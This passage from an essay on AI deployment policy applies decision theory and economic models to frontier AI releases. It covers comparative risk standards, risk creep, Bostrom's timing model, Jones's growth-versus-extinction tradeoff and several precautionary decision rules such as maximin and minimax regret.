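Parfit also thought it was a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of a joint result. In his example, four people are needed to save a hundred trapped miners. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you joined, your equal share would be 25 lives, but the ten would die and the miners would have been saved without you, so you should go. What others will do does matter when you could do more good elsewhere.

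Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the new policy, defended it on roughly this ground in a post in February 2026. He doesn't think one company's pause would do much good if the others continued, and he argues that a company can do more by staying near the frontier, working on safety measures that others may copy and pressing for regulation. He also argues that if a company has promised to stop unless it meets a standard it can't reach, its staff come under pressure to decide that the model isn't dangerous enough for the promise to apply. With ambitious but achievable goals, they can report the risk honestly and still have something to work towards.

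We can test the first of these reasons with the LessWrong numbers. If one developer leaves, the risk falls to 86.4%. If it stays and only makes its own system safer, the total can't go below 86.4%, because the other two still create that much risk between them. Staying is better only if the developer makes the others safer. If its research reduced the chance of failure equally at all three companies, that chance would have to fall from 80% to below about 66% for the world to be better off than if the developer had left. That is possible, and a developer that leaves may also lose its influence over laws that could slow the others. But the condition is demanding, and a company that relies on this defence should be able to show that its competitors have adopted its safety methods. Under Anthropic's policy, that evidence would belong in the required account of benefits and of efforts to encourage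 regulation.

Karnofsky's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. The disputes over the factor of 1.97 show how much can depend on a judgement near a threshold. But the new policy replaces the staff's old reason to underrate their own model with a reason to overrate the danger from other developers' models.

The example also gives a strong argument for agreements between developers, because the risk from all three falls to zero if they all stop. In Appendix A, Anthropic takes a step towards such an agreement by promising to match its competitors if they can all show that they have contained the risk. A conditional promise like this can start cooperation only if some developer is willing to show its safeguards first.

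### Drift

A comparison with existing models can also go wrong over time, even if every company measures honestly and there is only one of them. Suppose a regulator allows each release to raise the accepted risk by up to one tenth, and then treats the new level as the baseline for the next release. After *k* releases that use the full allowance, the accepted risk is:

R_k = R_0 × 1.1^k

If each decision allows a 10% rise in risk over the previous release, the risk doubles after a little over seven releases and reaches about 4.2 times the original (1.1^15) after fifteen. Three companies that each release five models would reach that point without any of them noticing much change. GovAI calls this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". GovAI adds that standards can also fall suddenly, when one company lowers its safeguards and several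 others invoke their clauses at once.

The result depends heavily on how the regulator words the rule. If each release gets a new allowance measured against the original risk, fifteen releases raise the risk to 2.5 times the original. If all releases share a single allowance, the risk never exceeds 1.1 times the original, and once the allowance is used up, a company can add risk only after someone removes some. Few of the companies' clauses are precise enough to show which version applies.

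Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. A new drug may pass a non-inferiority trial despite being slightly worse than the standard treatment, and then become the new standard. After several rounds, doctors may be prescribing something no better than a placebo. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated long series of such trials and found that biocreep was rare, except when the standard treatment no longer worked as well as it had in earlier trials. An antibiotic, for example, can become less effective as bacteria develop resistance.

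That is reassuring for medicine, but AI lacks several of the safeguards that protect patients. Drug researchers can choose the best proven treatment as the comparator, whereas an AI company might choose the riskiest available model. Researchers can often use older placebo trials to estimate how well the standard treatment works, then set the margin so that the new drug keeps a good part of that benefit. Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the harms that frontier models might cause. A new drug also usually replaces the old one for a given patient, whereas people can go on using existing AI models alongside a new one, or combine them.

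The world of 2023 is the closest thing AI has to a placebo group. A trial like Hong and colleagues' can still approximate it by giving one group the internet without language models. If researchers repeated the trial with each generation of models, they could measure the total increase over that baseline instead of the increase over the previous generation. They would have to correct for changes in the control group, since novices who have spent years with AI tutors may know more biology than novices did in 2025. Comparison with such a group would make every new model look less dangerous than it is.

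## The risks of not deploying

A comparison with the world of 2023 shows how much danger AI has added since then, but people were dying in 2023 too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the current number at 170,000 a day, from disease, ageing and other causes. If an AI system could save some of these people, then holding it back also costs lives. The argument has four premises:

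1. People now die in huge numbers from disease, ageing and other hazards.
2. Advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths.
3. Withholding it therefore lets people die whom it would have saved.
4. A fair standard counts these deaths as well as the ones AI might cause.

Anyone who uses a comparative standard has to accept the last premise, because the baseline includes everything that happens without deployment. Steel's consistency test also requires a regulator to count the harms of a precaution. But a death from delay may count for less than a death from deployment. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that a late cure is a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before the discovery. Another replied that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating.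 The distinction matters for blame, but a regulator choosing between two policies still has a reason to prefer the one under which fewer people die.

Kalra and Groves made the same argument for driverless cars and could draw on decades of crash statistics. No comparable statistics exist for superintelligence, so the toll has to be estimated with a model.

### The surgical patient

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. Without surgery, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up over time. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on whether a better surgeon will be available later.

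Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

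(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even chance depends on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the break-even chance would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubt about whether the life-extending treatments will work matters less than one might expect. If they have only a 10% chance of working, a successful launch gives an average of 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even chance is still 77%. The figure is the same if the treatments work but only one person in ten can get them, although the other nine would have taken the risk without benefiting.

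Bostrom has told critics that the 97% is not a level of risk he considers acceptable. It only shows when life expectancy goes up.

### How long to wait

The break-even calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety research makes the launch less dangerous but people go on dying. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The expected years of life after a launch at time *t* are:

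E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment comes when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

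Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, for example from 20% to 18%. Then *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 18.6%, so a world that starts at 20% should wait eight months. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
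| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate rate. If research makes hardly any progress, waiting gains little, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is, so Bostrom next applies a discount of 3% a year. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this raises the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting affects the now-or-never choice even more. The 40 years become worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even chance drops from 97% to 44%. If the treatments also took 20 years to reach people, it would drop to about 21%. Bostrom also assumes that life after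 a successful launch would be twice as good. This offsets some of the effect of discounting, and the best choice in the 20% case is then to launch at once.

His last adjustment is for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, because the extra years are worth less to them than the years they already expect. Allowing for this moves the 20% case from an immediate launch to a wait of 1.1 years, and the 50% case from 6.7 years to 8.4. He takes the degree of risk aversion from studies in health economics, but it is fairly mild. Without discounting, a person with these preferences would accept a 50% chance of immediate death in return for a life about 2.6 times as long, which many people would refuse.

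Safety research may also go fastest once the dangerous system exists and can be studied. Bostrom therefore favours building superintelligence quickly and pausing just before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it becomes available, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years. After that pause, the risk is still about 10%.

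### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He considers higher consumption, a benefit that can arrive without any medical breakthrough. In his basic model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same small chance of causing extinction every year.

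The stopping rule is easy to derive. Let *g* be the growth from another year of AI, δ the chance of extinction in that year, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year adds *g* and puts *v* at risk with probability δ, so the planner should stop when

δ × *v* = *g*

As people get richer, *v* rises because extra consumption matters less to them than staying alive. For example, if growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption (*v* = 6), the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, this takes 40 years. People would then consume about 55 times as much, and the total extinction risk over the period would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes about four and a half years, and the total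 risk is about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice between them changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about eight.

The acceptable risk rises further when AI also lengthens life. More wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable, but another 40 years may be worth nearly as much as the first 40. If AI doubled life expectancy and did nothing else, someone who cared only about expected years would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50%. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth, and a developer who promises mainly growth can't use Bostrom's figures to justify such risks.

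Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to ask whether pausing for safety work is worthwhile. His table of optimal pauses contained a coding error. He corrected the code in August 2025, and it now shows that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

### Can faster technology be safer?

Bostrom and Jones both treat speed and safety as a tradeoff. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, up to a point, there is no such tradeoff. If dangerous technology already exists, halting progress isn't safe, because the danger continues for as long as the world stays at that stage.

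Suppose a civilization has nuclear weapons but no reliable defence against them, and has a 0.2% chance of destroying itself each year. If it takes 100 years to get past this stage, the total risk is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, so that the stage lasts only 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. Growth can also make people willing to spend more on safety, for the reason given in Jones's model. The yearly risk would then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

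This argument applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which builds up over time. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as the first launch of a superintelligent system. In a passage that 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) reproduces, they write that if faster growth only brings these steps forward, their cumulative risk stays the same. But if two dangerous experiments in one year are more than twice as risky as one, faster growth increases the cumulative risk. They conclude that the safest rate of growth is finite, but above zero as long as any state risk exists.

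That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to releasing a particular AI model quickly, because growth can slow without stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version is also about acceleration across all sectors. If AI speeds up while vaccines, cyber defence and alignment research don't, dangers can arrive before the remedies for them.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the argument linking wealth to safety. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made consumption the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The later versions treat technology as the source, which answers part of the objection. But they still depend on governments spending their new wealth on safety, and according to the 2024 abstract, acceleration can raise the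 risk if policy fails badly enough.

### "Never" or a few years later

The 97% result is an argument against forgoing superintelligence permanently, as the ban in Sanders and Casar's bill would require. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, would allow development once its conditions are met. Most delays that companies and governments consider last weeks or months, and the calculation for them is different. In Bostrom's model, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points.

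Even two points is probably too many. The model gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people alive now are young enough to wait a few years, and their deaths come later than the model assumes. At the actual death rate, a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by only about half a percentage point. A delay of six weeks, the length Anthropic chose for its next model, would need to cut it by less than a tenth of a point, even if it held up superintelligence by the full six weeks. In the 20% case, the best wait becomes several years instead of eight months. (The break-even figure of 97% doesn't change, because it uses only the 40-year average.)

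Bostrom's better argument against delay is that a pause may not end when it should. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, computing power could accumulate during the pause and make later progress more explosive, or a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. In the model, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, a one-in-100 chance that a pause becomes permanent reduces expected life by as much as an extra 0.8 percentage points of risk, which is more than the loss from deaths during a one-year pause. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000, and it surely depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that his analysis doesn't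 by itself support any particular policy.

The harm from delay is a serious objection to never deploying advanced AI, but a fairly weak objection to waiting until next year. That second objection is weaker still if people would learn something useful by waiting.

### The same cures from safer systems

The second premise is that advanced AI could save lives, but the models require the stronger premise that nothing less dangerous could. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to this. One called it a false dichotomy, since AI tools without broad autonomy might deliver much of the medical progress. Another, quetzal_rainbow, pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning is also a good argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics also offers a small chance of a very long life, and it doesn't kill anyone else if it fails.

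Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would make it sensible to wait longer. In his paper, he accepts that it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now if people learned that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He doubts that this will happen soon, because longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. But as another commenter complained, he gives probabilities for almost everything except such progress, the one development he says could considerably postpone the best launch date.

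A comparative standard should use the best available alternative as its baseline. If a narrow system can find new drugs, the benefit of a riskier general system is only the additional lives it saves or how much sooner it delivers the drugs. A developer who cites cures for cancer as a reason to deploy should therefore explain why the cures need this particular system. General intelligence could well speed up research in ways that a narrow tool can't, but the developer still has to show this, and can't do so by citing the 170,000 deaths a day.

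### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom's 2026 model gives these people no weight, but his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* took an impersonal view, which counts possible future lives too. Bostrom summarizes the paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would take up 1% of that time, so it would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On this view, a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the future's value.

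Delaying AGI to make it safer leaves civilization exposed to other dangers in the meantime, which limits how long it makes sense to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys civilization first. Suppose other hazards have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and the risk from launching AGI starts at 20% but safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Civilization then has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, when the risk at launch is about 1%. If the other hazards are ten times as likely, the best wait is about eight years and the risk at launch is about 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

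Few people hold either view in its pure form. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cut the chance of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and the people making the sacrifice could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The short delays therefore depend on giving later generations almost no weight.

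The commenter habryka made a philosophical version of this point, arguing that if an earlier generation had reasoned as Bostrom's model does, it would have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that philosophers normally work out what follows from a single moral theory, and that he doesn't endorse this one as the whole truth. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited survey research in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but answered that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. habryka's argument is stronger, because even a little concern for future generations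 lengthens the model's optimal delay from months to years.

### Operating on everyone

A company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, unlike a heart patient, who decides about their own body. Imposing a risk can be fair when it works to everyone's advantage, but the advantages here are unequal. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and he argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should therefore move faster. But healthy children have the most to lose from an early launch, and they have no say in the decision.

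What people want also depends on more than self-interest. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours haste, and that AI could help people understand their world better than they do now. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis. The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, an age at which Bostrom's reasoning should make an early launch more attractive to him than to most people. But he calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

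Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One commenter pointed out that his break-even case is then equivalent to a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would call that deal monstrous, yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, it is better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same, and that the deal would also leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that raising average life expectancy isn't enough to justify gambling with other people's lives.

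The model also understates how bad a failed launch could be by counting it as death. A commenter pointed out that powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, the break-even chance of failure is lower than 97%, but nobody has calculated how much lower.

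## Decision rules when probabilities are unknown

Bostrom and Jones both assume a chance of catastrophe in their models, such as 20% at launch or 1% a year. Nobody has measured that chance for a real AI system, and specialists give very different estimates from the same evidence. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing anyway, some of which need only a range of probabilities and others none, but different rules can lead to different choices in the same situation.

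The economist Frank Knight first distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND extended the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), defining uncertainty as deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how good or bad they would be. With AI, disagreement alone can create deep uncertainty. If one laboratory's experts are sure that the chance of disaster is 0.01% and another's are sure that it is 5%, each group thinks it faces an ordinary risk, but a regulator who has to listen to both faces deep uncertainty.

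*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a scale of uncertainty that runs from having enough data for statistics to not knowing what one doesn't know. All the rules discussed here assume a usable list of outcomes.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known argument that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the bet is right. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. When the choice is instead between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most people choose "black or yellow".

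No single set of probabilities fits both popular choices. Someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black seems to think red is more likely. Yellow adds the same chance to each bet in the second pair, so that person should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The popular bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow", and the other two don't. A player who judges each bet by the worst possible mix of balls will make both popular choices, because black could have no chance of winning and "red or yellow" could have as little as one in three. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

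Ellsberg thought these choices could be reasonable. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin and betting on black for heads and yellow for tails. The chance of winning is then one in three whatever the mix, the same as for red. That is a good reply about urns, but a developer can't toss a coin to choose between betting that a system is safe and betting that it is defective, because releasing the system is always a bet that it is safe.

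### One release under five rules

Suppose a finished system is either safe or has a hidden defect that would cause a catastrophe. The developer can deploy it now, delay deployment to test it, or never deploy it. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| | System is safe | System is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −10,000 |
| Delay | +80 | 0 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

Testing always finds the defect in this example, so delay costs a fifth of the benefit of a safe system and prevents the catastrophe.

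**Expected utility**, the standard rule, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the chance of a defect, then

deploy = 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

delay = 80(1 − *p*)

Deploying is better than delaying only if *p* is below 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. Forgoing is never better than delaying.

The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, advises governments facing climate change to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value. That guess could be badly wrong. If the developer's best guess is 0.1%, deployment looks better than delay by about 10 points, but if the true chance is 5%, deployment is worse by about 481 points.

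A defender of expected utility can answer that the best guess should be an average of all the credible figures, not the most popular one. Someone who finds every value between 0.01% and 5% equally plausible should use 2.5%. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range should use about 0.8%, which is still four times the cutoff, so both would delay deployment. Expected utility is therefore already quite cautious when the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, and a developer who reports a central estimate of 0.1% without the spread makes deployment look better than it is. People who prefer other rules object that nobody has good grounds for any particular way of spreading belief.

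**Maximin** chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst cases here are −10,000 for deploying and 0 for delaying or forgoing. Any sensible tie-break favors delay, which is never worse than forgoing and may be better. Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

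**Minimax regret** selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. If the system is safe, delaying it has a regret of 20 points and forgoing it has a regret of 100. If the system is defective, deploying it has a regret of 10,000. Delay has the smallest maximum regret, at 20 points, so the rule selects it. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts lost benefits, but it needs numerical values rather than a ranking.

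Comparing options by their **worst expected value over a range** of probabilities is a compromise for people who can narrow the probability down but not to one figure, a state of belief philosophers call imprecise probability. As the chance of a defect rises from 0.01% to 5%, the expected value of deploying falls from 99 to −405 and that of delaying falls from 80 to 76, so delay has the better minimum. Only the top of the range affects the result, and the rule would favor deployment if the highest credible chance of a defect were below 0.2%. In effect, the rule applies expected utility but puts the burden of proof on the developer.

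Other rules for ranges of probabilities are more permissive. The rule that Mogensen and Thorstad call Liberal allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, which here includes both deployment and delay. The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst expected values, and deployment ranks first only if the best value gets more than 96% of the weight.

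*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes **robust satisficing** as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances, rather than trying to find the best option. Suppose an expected value of 50 is good enough. Delay achieves this across the whole range of defect chances, while deployment achieves it only up to about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the range.

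### A threat that strikes unless the system is deployed

Every rule so far favours delay unless the developer has good evidence that a defect is very unlikely. But in the example nothing bad happens while people wait. Suppose there is a third possibility, an existing threat that only this system can stop, such as a pandemic it would find the treatment for.

| | System is safe, no threat | System is defective | Threat strikes unless the system is deployed |
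|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −10,000 | +100 |
| Delay | +80 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

All three options now have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. This resembles Sunstein's paralysis objection, except that a tie permits every option, while the rule he attacks forbids them all. A common tie-break is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which are +100 for deploying and 0 for the others, so deployment would win however improbable the threat. Maximin would also produce a tie if the system couldn't stop the threat, as with an asteroid that would hit whatever anyone did.

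Minimax regret handles the asteroid better, because a loss that no choice could have prevented adds no regret. When the table includes the threat, the rule narrowly selects deployment. The largest regret is 10,000 for deploying and 10,100 for delaying or forgoing. The difference is the ordinary benefit of 100 that the system would bring while stopping the threat. If the loss from a defect were 10,200, the rule would select delay. Neither result depends on whether the threat is likely or almost impossible.

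Expected utility does take this into account. If *q* is the chance of the threat, deploying is better than delaying when

100 − 10,100*p* > 80(1 − *p* − *q*) − 10,000*q*

which is very nearly *p* − *q* < 0.2%. This is a comparative standard. The chance of catastrophe with the system may exceed the chance without it by up to 0.2 percentage points. The margin comes from the other payoffs. It is roughly the benefit of deploying now rather than later, 20, divided by the size of the catastrophe, 10,000. So a company that wants a generous margin has to show that waiting would cost a lot, even apart from the threat.

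Choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value gives a similar result. If the chance of a defect could be as high as 5%, this rule selects deployment only if the chance of the threat could be as high as about 4.8%. Robust satisficing still favours delay if the chance of the threat lies anywhere between zero and 1%. In that range, if all combinations of the two probabilities are counted equally, delay has an expected value of at least 50 in about 28% of them, compared with 10% for deployment.

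Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the precautionary rule. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. The treatment might work, the lake might recover without it, or the lake might die either way. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the side effects as −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without, so minimax regret favors treatment. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. People who see AI as a remedy for other dangers have the same reason to prefer minimax regret, but they should first check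 that those dangers are realistic.

### When maximin is reasonable

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard counterexample to maximin in 1975. A New Yorker with a terrible job is offered a wonderful one in Chicago, but has to fly there. The plane might crash, which would be worse than keeping the terrible job, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay at home.

Stephen Gardiner answered such cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the rule applies. He took most of his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is plausible when:

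1. nobody can know the likelihoods, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic.

The New Yorker's flight to Chicago fails the first two conditions, because airlines' accident rates are public and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner's everyday example of his principle is buying insurance. He also argues that disagreements about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, and the same is true of disagreements about AI.

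AI meets the first condition fairly well for catastrophes. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for deployment decisions. But even a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision. In the example without the threat, it doesn't matter whether the chance of a defect is 1% or 5%, because both are far above the 0.2% cutoff. The lack of a precise figure matters only when the credible range includes values on both sides of the cutoff.

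Whether the second condition holds depends on the length of the delay. Most people would give up little if a slightly better assistant came out six weeks late. They could lose far more from a permanent ban on a system that might cure diseases, and Bostrom's estimate of 170,000 deaths a day shows why many people would care about the gains. It also depends on the person, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer for a cure than a patient with cancer can. The condition therefore supports short delays much better than bans. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it more strictly, as applying when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, AI could meet the condition even if the gains were huge, but the argument would then rest mainly on the value of survival rather than on uncertainty.

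Extinction or permanent loss of control is clearly unacceptable, so deployment can meet the third condition for using maximin. But the option maximin selects must also guarantee a minimum that people can live with. Delay doesn't guarantee that minimum if some realistic catastrophe would happen without the system.

The fourth condition determines whether such a catastrophe belongs in the table. Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility, "rather than a far-fetched fantasy". The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make some loss of control realistic, but they are much weaker evidence that extinction is. The same test applies to an existing threat that the system is meant to prevent. Those who cite one need a plausible account of how it would cause harm and how the system would prevent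 that harm.

Harsanyi would not have accepted that missing statistics justify maximin. He thought that a rational person always forms some probabilities, and gives every possibility an equal chance if there is nothing else to go on. Assigning equal chances doesn't work well here, because the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If each of the three states in the larger table has a probability of one third, deployment beats delay by about 40 points. If the analyst lists two kinds of defect instead of one and gives each of the four states a probability of one quarter, delay beats deployment by about 2,470 points.

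His counterexample still raises some problems for Gardiner's rule. Suppose evidence slowly accumulates that a defect is very unlikely. At some point the probabilities become reliable enough to use expected utility instead of maximin, and the verdict can suddenly change from delay to deployment. This rarely matters, because when people care little about the gains, expected utility also rejects the danger unless its probability is tiny. But then Gardiner's rule adds little to expected utility in most of the cases where it applies. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner by the philosopher Mariam Thalos, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and points to the variety of precautionary practices in navigation.

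### Giving catastrophe absolute priority

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed another formal version of precaution in 2021. They give each outcome two scores, called lexical utilities because the first takes priority, like the first letter in dictionary order. The first score is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers the second score only to break a tie. Daniel Steel and Bartha extended the model to several catastrophic risks at once in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

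In the smaller table, this rule selects delay if the chance of a defect is above zero, even one in a trillion, so it works as a zero-risk standard. When the table includes the threat, every option carries some catastrophic risk, and the rule selects deployment if a defect is less likely than the threat. It then works as a comparative standard with a margin of zero, and the decision-maker only needs to know which of the two probabilities is larger.

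The model avoids Peterson's contradiction by rejecting the requirement that some ordinary benefit be able to make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018) points out in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that most people do accept such tradeoffs. His example is AI research, which people support for safer roads and better diagnoses even when they know that scholars have warned of catastrophe. He also shows that milder versions of precaution have trouble with tradeoffs.

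One such version ignores very small increases in the likelihood of catastrophe. Suppose each upgrade of a model brings large benefits and raises that likelihood by too little to count. The rule then prefers each upgrade to the one before. But the last model may be so much more dangerous than the first that the rule prefers the first to the last, so its preferences form a cycle. Another version ignores any likelihood below a threshold. That avoids the cycle, but a regulator who ignores a 0.01% risk each time will approve a hundred independent models that together carry a risk of about 1%. To apply the threshold consistently, the regulator would have to consider together every model it will ever face.

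Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines the version that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down in a pandemic. Its experts agree that the largest number of patients who might need intensive care is just below the level the government considers catastrophic, so a large enough economic gain would justify staying open. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts one more patient, enough to reach that level. If there is any chance that this expert is right, this version implies that no economic gain could justify staying open, but one more patient can't plausibly matter that much.

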